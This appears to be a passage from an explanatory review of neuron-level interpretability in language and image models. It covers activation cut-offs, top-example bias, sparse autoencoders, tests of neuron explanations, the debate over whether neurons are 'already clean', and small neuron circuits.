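The study gives two main reasons for this. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the furthest points in a given direction come from different kinds of text. Sentences close together in that space also tend to be similar, so the top ten usually have something in common. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern in the top ten is not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

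The cut-off for a top-ten list can also differ between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the top ten activations between pairs of collections, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the weakest of the ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more than the strongest sentence from the other.

Some trends extended across a neuron's whole range. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Such trends appeared for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

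These neurons are entries in the output vector of BERT's final layer, not hidden units of an MLP layer, so the percentages may not apply to MLP neurons. The advice to test a label on several kinds of text applies to both kinds of neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) responds to the BERT result by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, based on when it activates, does not mention John. Looking at the output reveals a consistent role that is hard to see from the neuron's inputs, but it does not make top examples from one kind of text any more reliable.

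The neuron adds "John" through its negative activations, so a list of its highest activations would also miss this role. The tool in *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) separates the four sign combinations of a gated neuron, because the combinations can have quite different functions. An observer of a gated neuron has to choose which signs to examine as well as how strong an activation must be to count.

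### Keeping a fixed fraction

Network Dissection, a method for labelling neurons in image networks, counts a fixed top fraction of each neuron's activations as active. It then compares the active areas with labelled objects in the images. Using a fraction instead of a fixed activation level makes neurons with different scales easier to compare, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 3 leaves the same ones in the top fraction.

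The choice of fraction still affects the label. For the invented neuron, the top 0.02% of tokens corresponds to a cut-off of 4, and the top 0.2% includes every firing. The top 1% would contain 10,000 tokens, but the neuron fires on only 2,000 of them.

A fixed fraction also favours concepts whose frequency is close to that fraction. Suppose the fraction is 1% and a neuron detects its concept perfectly. If the concept appears in 10% of inputs, the method can count at most a tenth of its appearances as active, so the neuron gets a poor score for recall. If the concept appears in 0.1% of inputs and the neuron has small nonzero activations elsewhere, at least nine tenths of the inputs in the top 1% do not contain it, so the neuron gets a poor score for precision.

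Researchers have used similar on-off masks for language models. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a method that compares a neuron's mask with the presence of various concepts, then combines concepts into an explanation. The explanation can include cooking and chemistry, but it cannot show that cooking accounts for most of the strongest activations, because the mask has the same value for an activation of 4.1 as for one of 9.

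### Sampling the whole range

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of the 512 ReLU neurons in a one-layer language model. To avoid relying on the strongest examples, they divided the activation range of each neuron or SAE unit, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

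One of the study's authors scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and SAE units without knowing which kind each interval came from. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the scorer could not suggest what the neuron represented. The median for intervals from SAE units was 12, and the study considers scores above 8 quite interpretable. Stronger activations fitted the proposed explanations better than weaker ones.

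Sampling from evenly spaced activation intervals gives much better evidence than ten top examples, but it does not reflect how often each activation level occurs. If the invented neuron's highest activation is 10, the range below 4 covers 40% of the scale but 90% of the firings. Averaging scores across the intervals would therefore make the neuron look more consistent than a random sample of its firings would. Bricken and colleagues corrected for uneven sampling when they scored explanations automatically.

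They also examined a few SAE units in detail, including one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the unit. That share is only 25% when the unit is barely active and rises to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even among the weakest activations, a token is therefore about 190 times as likely to be in Arabic script as in the training data overall.

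A weak activation on the wrong kind of text might be interference. It could also mean the SAE has learned a direction slightly different from the feature's true direction, so other features activate the unit a little.

Sometimes, however, the fault is in the label. Another unit responds to DNA sequences, and the study tested it with a rule that recognised only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Many of the unit's weaker activations seemed wrong by this rule, but almost all the apparent errors the study shows were in DNA sequences with spaces or other extra characters. The unit also fired on the characters "5'-", which often come just before a sequence. Removing its activation there made the model worse at predicting what followed.

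Low recall can also be misleading. The Arabic unit did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", but another unit that responds to Arabic script did.

### Testing explanations against activations

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

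Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They required the neuron to activate above zero on every phrase that fits the explanation and on no others. They wrote test sentences containing phrases that fit, and searched a large text collection for phrases that activated the neuron.

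On average, neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted those explanations. The study calls the first figure precision and the second recall, because it treats the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron activates. We treated the cooking neuron as a detector, so the names are swapped there. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

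An explanation can contain these errors and still get a high score from GPT-4. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts, which has about a 0.05% chance of happening if one text in 10,000 contains it. The cooking neuron has a similar problem, because its five strongest activations are all on cooking and there is a 99% chance that it does not fire on any of five random tokens.

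A cut-off of zero is a strict test, because a label that describes strong activations well may fail on weak ones. However, the study also trained a simple classifier on each neuron's activation, which amounts to learning a better cut-off. This raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.56 to 0.60. A poor cut-off therefore explains little of the error in these tests.

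Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as their explanations implied. For prompts such as "The year after 2000 is", they replaced a neuron's activation with its value for a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that single neurons carried the concepts named in the neurons' explanations.

More recent descriptions seem to do better, but they were tested differently. A judge model using the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues generated for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random text. Random text rarely contains near misses such as "2001", so this figure is not comparable with an F1 score of 0.56.

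### Do concepts have their own activation ranges?

An observer could give each concept a lower and an upper limit instead of choosing one cut-off. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for neurons that respond to several concepts. Like the BERT study, it uses "neuron" to mean an entry in a layer's output, not an MLP unit. It mostly uses the second-to-last layer.

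Researchers recorded activations on texts with known labels, such as news articles about sport, business, technology or world affairs. A single neuron's activations for a single label roughly followed a bell curve, and different labels often had different averages. They defined a concept's range as its average plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which includes about 99% of a bell curve.

To test these ranges, they tried to remove one concept from a model. They either set whole neurons to zero or set them to zero only when their activations fell within the concept's range. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the concept they were trying to remove and for the other concepts:

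| Model and dataset | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Others, whole neurons | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

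Removing only the range did about as much damage to the target as removing whole neurons, and usually less to everything else. It also did less harm to general language ability. In the news experiment, removing whole neurons raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8, while removing only the ranges raised it to 8.0. However, GPT-2's confidence in the other news categories fell more with the range method.

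The similar damage to the target is unsurprising, because the range includes nearly all of the target's activations. Some of the benefit for other concepts is also to be expected, because setting fewer activations to zero should usually do less damage, even if the range's limits are in the wrong place.

Llama's results show how far the ranges are from being separate. Removing a single news category still lowered accuracy on the others by 48 points. Suppose two concepts have bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The share of the second concept's activations that fall in the first concept's range depends on the distance between their averages:

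| Distance between averages | Second concept's activations in the first concept's range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

Two averages can therefore differ clearly while the ranges overlap almost completely. When Haider and colleagues compared pairs of concepts in Llama, the activations overlapped by more than 75% in 28% of comparisons for news and 42% for emotions. In BERT, the figure for encyclopedia topics was 4%. Some GPT-2 neurons had partly separate ranges, but neuron 675, one of the researchers' examples, had nearly the same activations for every news category. Overlap was greater in GPT-2's early layers.

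Even when ranges are separate, the network may not use them separately. A neuron's activation, a, normally reaches later layers through a fixed outgoing weight, so an activation of 9 pushes in the same direction as an activation of 6, only harder. To respond to the middle range alone, the network needs several thresholds. For example,

max(0, a − 4) − 2 max(0, a − 6) + max(0, a − 8)

is zero when a is below 4 or above 8, and reaches its highest value, 2, when a is 6. Three later ReLU neurons could compute this. For the cooking neuron, such a combination would respond to the range where chemistry is most common, but about half of its responses would still come from cooking.

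### Removing weak activations

We can also use the model's predictions to decide which activations matter. If setting the weak ones to zero hardly changes the predictions, an observer has a reason to focus on the strong ones.

Tigges and colleagues ran their test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total, and the 2.9% rise in loss we saw earlier came from keeping only the 320 (7.8%) with the strongest activations.

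The study also reports that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. This supports a cut-off that excludes most activations but keeps far more than a top-ten list does. In a sample of a million tokens, about 60,000 of a neuron's activations would lie in those two tails.

Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning separately, using the double-negative activations of gated neurons. This suggests that the strongest activations alone were not enough for reasoning, even though average loss had barely risen. It also fits Kong and colleagues' finding that removing negative gate values from certain neurons damages grammar.

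### Larger models need more neurons

The 2.9% result comes from one model, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert in each layer unchanged. This expert processes every token without being selected by the router. inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that including the shared expert raises the percentage of active neurons that the method keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. We would expect this if the shared expert has about 512 neurons, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of always keeping the shared expert, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

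The same post, published on November 28, 2026, tests 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six use a mixture of experts, and the other 17 are dense, meaning every token passes through all of each MLP layer. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons it had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose:

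| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens, or 215,000 in a million. A smaller share therefore leaves fewer cases for a neuron's label to cover. An explanation of a whole prediction has to account for all the neurons needed, and larger models need more of them.

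The results for mixture-of-experts models may not carry over to dense ones. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers, and that the difference grows when the router uses a smaller share of the experts.

Some of this apparent clarity may come from the router, because it determines which tokens an expert's neurons receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post does not report this test for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token the model is processing.

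### What a small rise in loss can hide

Language-model loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. If the average is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058. If the loss rises equally on every token, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%. But the average also rises by 0.058 if the loss stays the same on 99% of tokens and rises by 5.8 on the other 1%, where the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 330.

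Most tokens in ordinary text do not depend on any given skill, so a model could lose a rare skill without much change in its average loss. Tests of single behaviours can reveal this. Shilov and colleagues identified nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that help add the plural "-s", and another nine that help choose between "there is" and "there are". They tested every subset of each group, along with the "always on" neurons, on prompts where the full group was both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals.

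A small change in the model's answer can also hide how much a neuron normally contributes, because other neurons may compensate when it is suppressed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. When the researchers suppressed an important neuron, others that had been inactive or had pushed towards the opposite answer began to support the model's verdict, and their support grew as the suppression became stronger.

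Setting activations to zero can also exaggerate their importance. The experiment by Tigges and colleagues removes 3,776 of the 4,096 activations at each layer. Suppose each of those changes a later neuron's weighted sum by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, they largely cancel and typically total about 0.6. If they all have the same sign, they total about 38. The weak activations then act together as a bias, and removing them changes which later neurons fire, even if none of them carries useful information on its own.

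As with negative gate values, using averages instead of zeros would preserve that constant contribution. But *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that averages, like zeros, can produce combinations of activations that the model does not normally encounter. Its main experiments instead replace an activation with the value it has on an alternative input. With all three methods, removing the neurons most important for one type of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct hurt that task more than removing neurons important for other tasks did. This result covers only the top 0.1% of neurons, so the methods might still disagree about weak activations.

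## Whether single neurons carry meaning

A pattern in the inputs that activate a neuron is evidence of how a network is organised only if random directions in the same layer show fewer such patterns. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image networks with the images furthest along random directions, each of which mixes many neurons. The random directions looked just as meaningful, so the researchers saw no reason to treat single neurons as special.

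Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2017 with Network Dissection, which compares a fixed top fraction of activations with labelled objects. They assembled images labelled pixel by pixel and found that single neurons could match concepts closely, as Quartz describes in *MIT researchers can now track AI’s decisions back to single neurons*. They also found that random directions matched fewer concepts.

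Szegedy's team counted any theme a viewer could find in a few top images as meaningful, whereas Bau's team required a match with a concept that someone had labelled in advance. Like Szegedy's team, the BERT study described earlier relied on top examples and found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known mixed neuron is 4e:55 in the image network InceptionV1. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others reported in *Zoom In* that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Popular explanations such as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it to introduce polysemanticity.

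Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew that reading in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for arbitrary mixing. On the new reading, 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears in both a pointed cat face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it.

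The new label is better than "cats and cars" because it predicts the neuron's responses to pictures that contain neither. It also predicts which pictures the neuron won't respond to. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as what they have in common. The two descriptions can both be partly right, and a threshold can affect which one seems more natural. Take an invented neuron with a weight of 2 on a V shape, 1 on other signs of a cat and 1 on other signs of a car:

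| Picture | Weighted sum | Activation, bias −2.5 | Activation, bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Front of a car | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Corner of a pool table | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Round cat face | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of −2.5, the neuron fires only for cats and cars, and someone would probably call it polysemantic. Raising the bias to −1.5 makes it fire for any V shape, but it still fires most strongly for cats and cars, so the strongest examples are the same at both biases.

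The real neuron fires for pool tables, as in the last column. One could test whether cats and cars add anything beyond their shape by comparing the neuron's activations on equally sharp V shapes with and without a cat or a car.

*Zoom In* also contained the circuit that first suggested superposition in this network. A car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer, as if it were stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. This removes an influential example of superposition, but it does not show that other networks lack it.

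### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most mixed neurons differently, as the result of recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something related, and then to something related to that. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily think that "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

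The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new last layer were easy to interpret. If the original network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, changing the design without adding neurons should not have helped this much.

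Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones different neurons responded to different kinds. Under superposition, we would instead expect small networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron. These results concern one family of image networks, though, and depend on someone's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

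Some neurons seem to mix unrelated meanings only because of the tools used to study them. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that "boat" would come next, but the tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another example, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings and some Bengali. Decoding the base64 revealed "pr" words.

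### What counts as one job

From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with gated neurons, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, and he finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

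The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the definition matters. Each step in its growth is reasonable, but enough reasonable steps can connect almost anything. An auditor who accepts such chains may also conclude that a neuron responding to an arbitrary mixture of concepts has a single function.

We can estimate how much this would matter. Suppose a share t of poles really has one job, and the auditor also finds one job in a fraction f of the rest. The reported share is then t + (1 − t)f. If that is 90%, the true share depends on how often the auditor is fooled:

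| Arbitrary mixtures that the auditor credits with one job | True share of poles with one job |
|---|---|
| 14% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |

Giving auditors sets of examples from random directions, without telling them which sets are random, would provide an estimate of f.

Cammarata partly answers Nanda's objection by arguing that why things share a neuron matters more than how many jobs we count. Following a neuron through training can show whether "diy" grew out of "iy" or an observer invented the connection afterwards. If it did grow out of "iy", that is good evidence against arbitrary packing. It is less help in predicting what the finished neuron responds to, since knowing that it began with "iy" would not lead someone to expect "do it yourself".

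Cammarata also accepts that the 90% depends on how weak an activation an auditor still counts, and treats it as a rough guide. Weak activations usually add related topics. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, while the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

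The cooking neuron from the previous section could fall into any of the audit's three groups, depending on the activation cut-off. Above 8, it responds only to cooking. Above 4, it responds to cooking and chemistry, which are two concepts unless the auditor counts both as "mixing substances". If we include every activation above zero, most of its firings have no clear explanation. The auditor has to decide whether cooking and chemistry are one concept only if the cut-off is low enough to include both.

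Counting poles instead of neurons also changes the result. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two jobs, one for each sign. Describing each sign separately makes sense for a gated neuron, but someone who records only the size of its activation will see both jobs mixed together.

### Why the 2023 figure is not a baseline

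News reports often compare the 90% with a figure of about 2% from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. In the 2023 project, 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable.

The 2023 study and the new audit differ in the model, the unit of counting and, even more, the definition of success. GPT-2 XL is much older and smaller than Qwen3-32B, and its GELU neurons have no strong negative pole. The 2023 score was the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from an explanation, while the new audit tests whether a pole has one main function.

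A neuron can respond to only one subject and still get a low score on the older test. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 40 of them in passages about ships, and a neuron fires equally strongly on ten of those 40 and on no other tokens. The explanation "ships" is correct but incomplete. If it leads GPT-4 to predict the same activation on all 40 and none elsewhere, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is only 0.41.

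A second audit examined GPT-2 XL again, which removes one of these differences. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using newer AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is about four percentage points. The same neurons looked mostly unreadable in 2023, so much of the change must come from better tools, a looser definition, or both.

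### Testing descriptions

One way to limit loose descriptions is to require them to predict something. Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, did this for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers then tested in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. The judge could still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose half the test passages activated the neuron and the judge was wrong on 5% of each half. If the neuron fires in only one ordinary passage in 1,000, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it flagged correctly.

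The simulation test is harder because the description has to predict the activation on each token. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and a good simulation should repair that damage. When the neuron was strongly active, simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be reversed, the simulation would reverse about 0.058.

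Text written with the help of descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that missed what a neuron mainly responds to would be unlikely to lead to such text. But if a neuron responds to two different things, a description of only one could still pass this test.

To look for additional functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use it. They grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model, and the rest had only a few. Activations on texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way, so a neuron with one mode may respond to more than one topic.

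One of their examples is a neuron that fires on "Colorado" and, rarely, on "tornado". An observer might connect the two words by their spelling or count them as separate meanings. Either way, the tornado cases are easy to miss. If they made up 1% of the neuron's strong firings, a random sample of 100 strong firings would have a 37% chance of including none. A description that mentioned only Colorado would be almost as accurate in the detection test as one that mentioned both.

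Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They also found that descriptions are more precise for stronger firings, on which the model depends more. Descriptions of random directions might also score well on these tests, so high scores alone would not be enough to answer Szegedy's objection. The study therefore includes random-direction baselines.

### What a neuron adds

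Shone and Dunlap avoid part of the problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron's outgoing weights are fixed, so it can push the model only in one direction or its opposite, whatever activates it.

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron from the previous section contributes one concept by this standard, although an auditor who looked at its inputs might count two. The 1% is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

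Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This makes neurons in different layers easier to compare.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether the readings are useful. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's outgoing weights to the model's activations steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. A neuron can be useful for detection and steering even if it has more than one meaning.

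### Crowded inputs and separate neurons

Superposition could exist in a language model without making its neurons polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through the model, but not in the MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

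One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and Linsefors doubts that correcting it would be worthwhile. Compression is also needed more in the token's list, which every layer has to share. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the list has 4,096 numbers, while each of the 32 MLP layers has 14,336 neurons. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's parameters into components, which found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons.

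A threshold allows a neuron to respond to one feature among many in superposition while filtering out weak interference from the others, as in Jermyn and colleagues' toy models. A gate can have a similar effect without an exact threshold. Superposition in a neuron's inputs is therefore not evidence that the neuron itself responds to several features.

Two observers could agree on a neuron's weights, bias and activation on every picture and still disagree about whether "V shape" is one concept or a loose name for several.

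### From readable neurons to an understood network

Cammarata also makes the more ambitious claim that researchers can study a network directly and that each neuron they understand will make the others easier to explain. According to the essay, as quoted by thezvi, larger models help because their neurons are narrower and each explanation has to fit with those around it. Cammarata calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs highly speculative.

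Nanda objects to this claim because researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Researchers could describe the neuron accurately on its own and still miss this.

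The choice of test text also limits how well we can interpret a neuron. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original purposes of interpretability research was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may miss behaviour that appears only on unusual prompts. The apparent meanings of the BERT neurons changed even between collections of ordinary text.

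Head Topics also reports the objection that a full explanation has to show how neurons connect into circuits. Several recent studies test this by finding the neurons a model needs for a particular behaviour.

### Neurons and dictionary features

The main alternative to reading neurons is to read the units of a sparse autoencoder or a similar learned dictionary. In a study by Colin and colleagues (2026), human participants found dictionary features from image networks easier to interpret than neurons, especially in deeper layers. If Cammarata is right that design faults make deep layers messy, the size of this advantage may vary between networks.

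Ease of reading is different from usefulness in explaining what a model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how many neurons or SAE units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

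For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons by their influence on the choice of verb. They then kept only the top neurons, set the others to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that the top neurons preserve. If the full model favours "are" by 4 points and has no preference when every neuron is set to its average, top neurons that preserve a 3.8-point preference have a faithfulness of 95%. The researchers also checked that setting the top neurons to their averages, rather than the others, removed the preference.

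About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two units. Circuits made from SAE units were about as small and faithful.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of the MLP layer's output as neurons. The outgoing weights mix the hidden neurons' activations to produce these entries, and no activation function acts on each entry separately. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the output entries had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the hidden neurons' activations. This fits the first section's argument that an activation function gives neurons a special status.

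The rest of the difference came from the method of ranking neurons. SAE units still had an advantage with integrated gradients, but it disappeared with RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step in the network with a multiplier that is fixed for a given input. For example, at a gate sum of −1, SiLU outputs −0.27, so RelP uses a multiplier of 0.27, although the true slope there is only 0.07. The researchers evaluated the circuits on the original model, so an error in this approximation could lead to a worse choice of neurons but could not make a bad circuit score well.

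They also traced a two-step task, finding the state a city is in and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer. This is closer to what people usually mean by a neuron carrying a concept, though here a set of neurons carries it rather than a single one. Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons have only one function, because they may do something unrelated on other prompts.

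### Groups that recur across prompts

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, whereas Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that together repeatedly influenced the model's next word. They called these groups communities and tested them on another ten million prompts.

A community passed the test on a given prompt if removing the community changed the prediction substantially, but keeping it and removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed the prediction very little. The researchers left a few "always on" neurons in place throughout. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

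One community has six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel sound after "an". They tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Keep the six and four "always on" neurons, remove the rest | 0.053 |
| Remove everything except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |

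Removing six neurons chosen at random usually had almost no effect. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers nearly preserved the prediction. Removing the six neurons under study did more harm than removing almost all the neurons, perhaps because the others push the model towards unsuitable words when those six are missing.

The community was also specific to the article "an", which ended 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests. Other communities completed fixed phrases, closed brackets, copied names from earlier in the text or added numbers.

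Small groups like this helped explain only a minority of predictions. At least one community of up to 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled communities. A community passed if it explained the contribution of at least one layer, which is much less than explaining the whole prediction. When one community had to account for at least twelve layers, the share of prompts fell to 3.3%.

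The successes were also mostly in wording and grammar. Communities for common phrases covered 31% of the explained prompts, those for suppressing particular tokens 20%, and those for retrieval and computation only 3%. Shilov and colleagues caution that their search may have missed other groups, partly because it looked only at the last position in each prompt. Small groups of neurons may therefore explain more than this search found, but the low coverage gives little support to the idea that researchers can already explain most of a model this way.

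### Why removing one neuron can mislead

The "an" community also shows why a single neuron can matter even if removing it does nothing. On 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues removed every possible combination of its six neurons, with the other neurons in those layers already removed except for the "always on" ones:

| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
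| All except the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| All except those two and a third | 2.20 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron can produce most of the group's effect alone, but if it is removed, the other five make up for it almost perfectly. Someone who removed only that neuron would wrongly conclude that it had no role in choosing the word after "an".

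Removing two neurons can change a language model's output far more than removing one, even without a threshold. The model turns its scores for possible next words into probabilities, which change little once one option is far ahead. Suppose the log-odds of a vowel start at −4, which favours a consonant, and each of three neurons adds 4. With all three, the log-odds are 8 and the probability of a vowel is 99.97%. Removing one neuron lowers the probability only to 98.2%, but removing two lowers it to 50%.

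Some groups lack this kind of backup. In a group that copies names from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The effect of removing a neuron therefore depends on both what it does and what the rest of its group can do.

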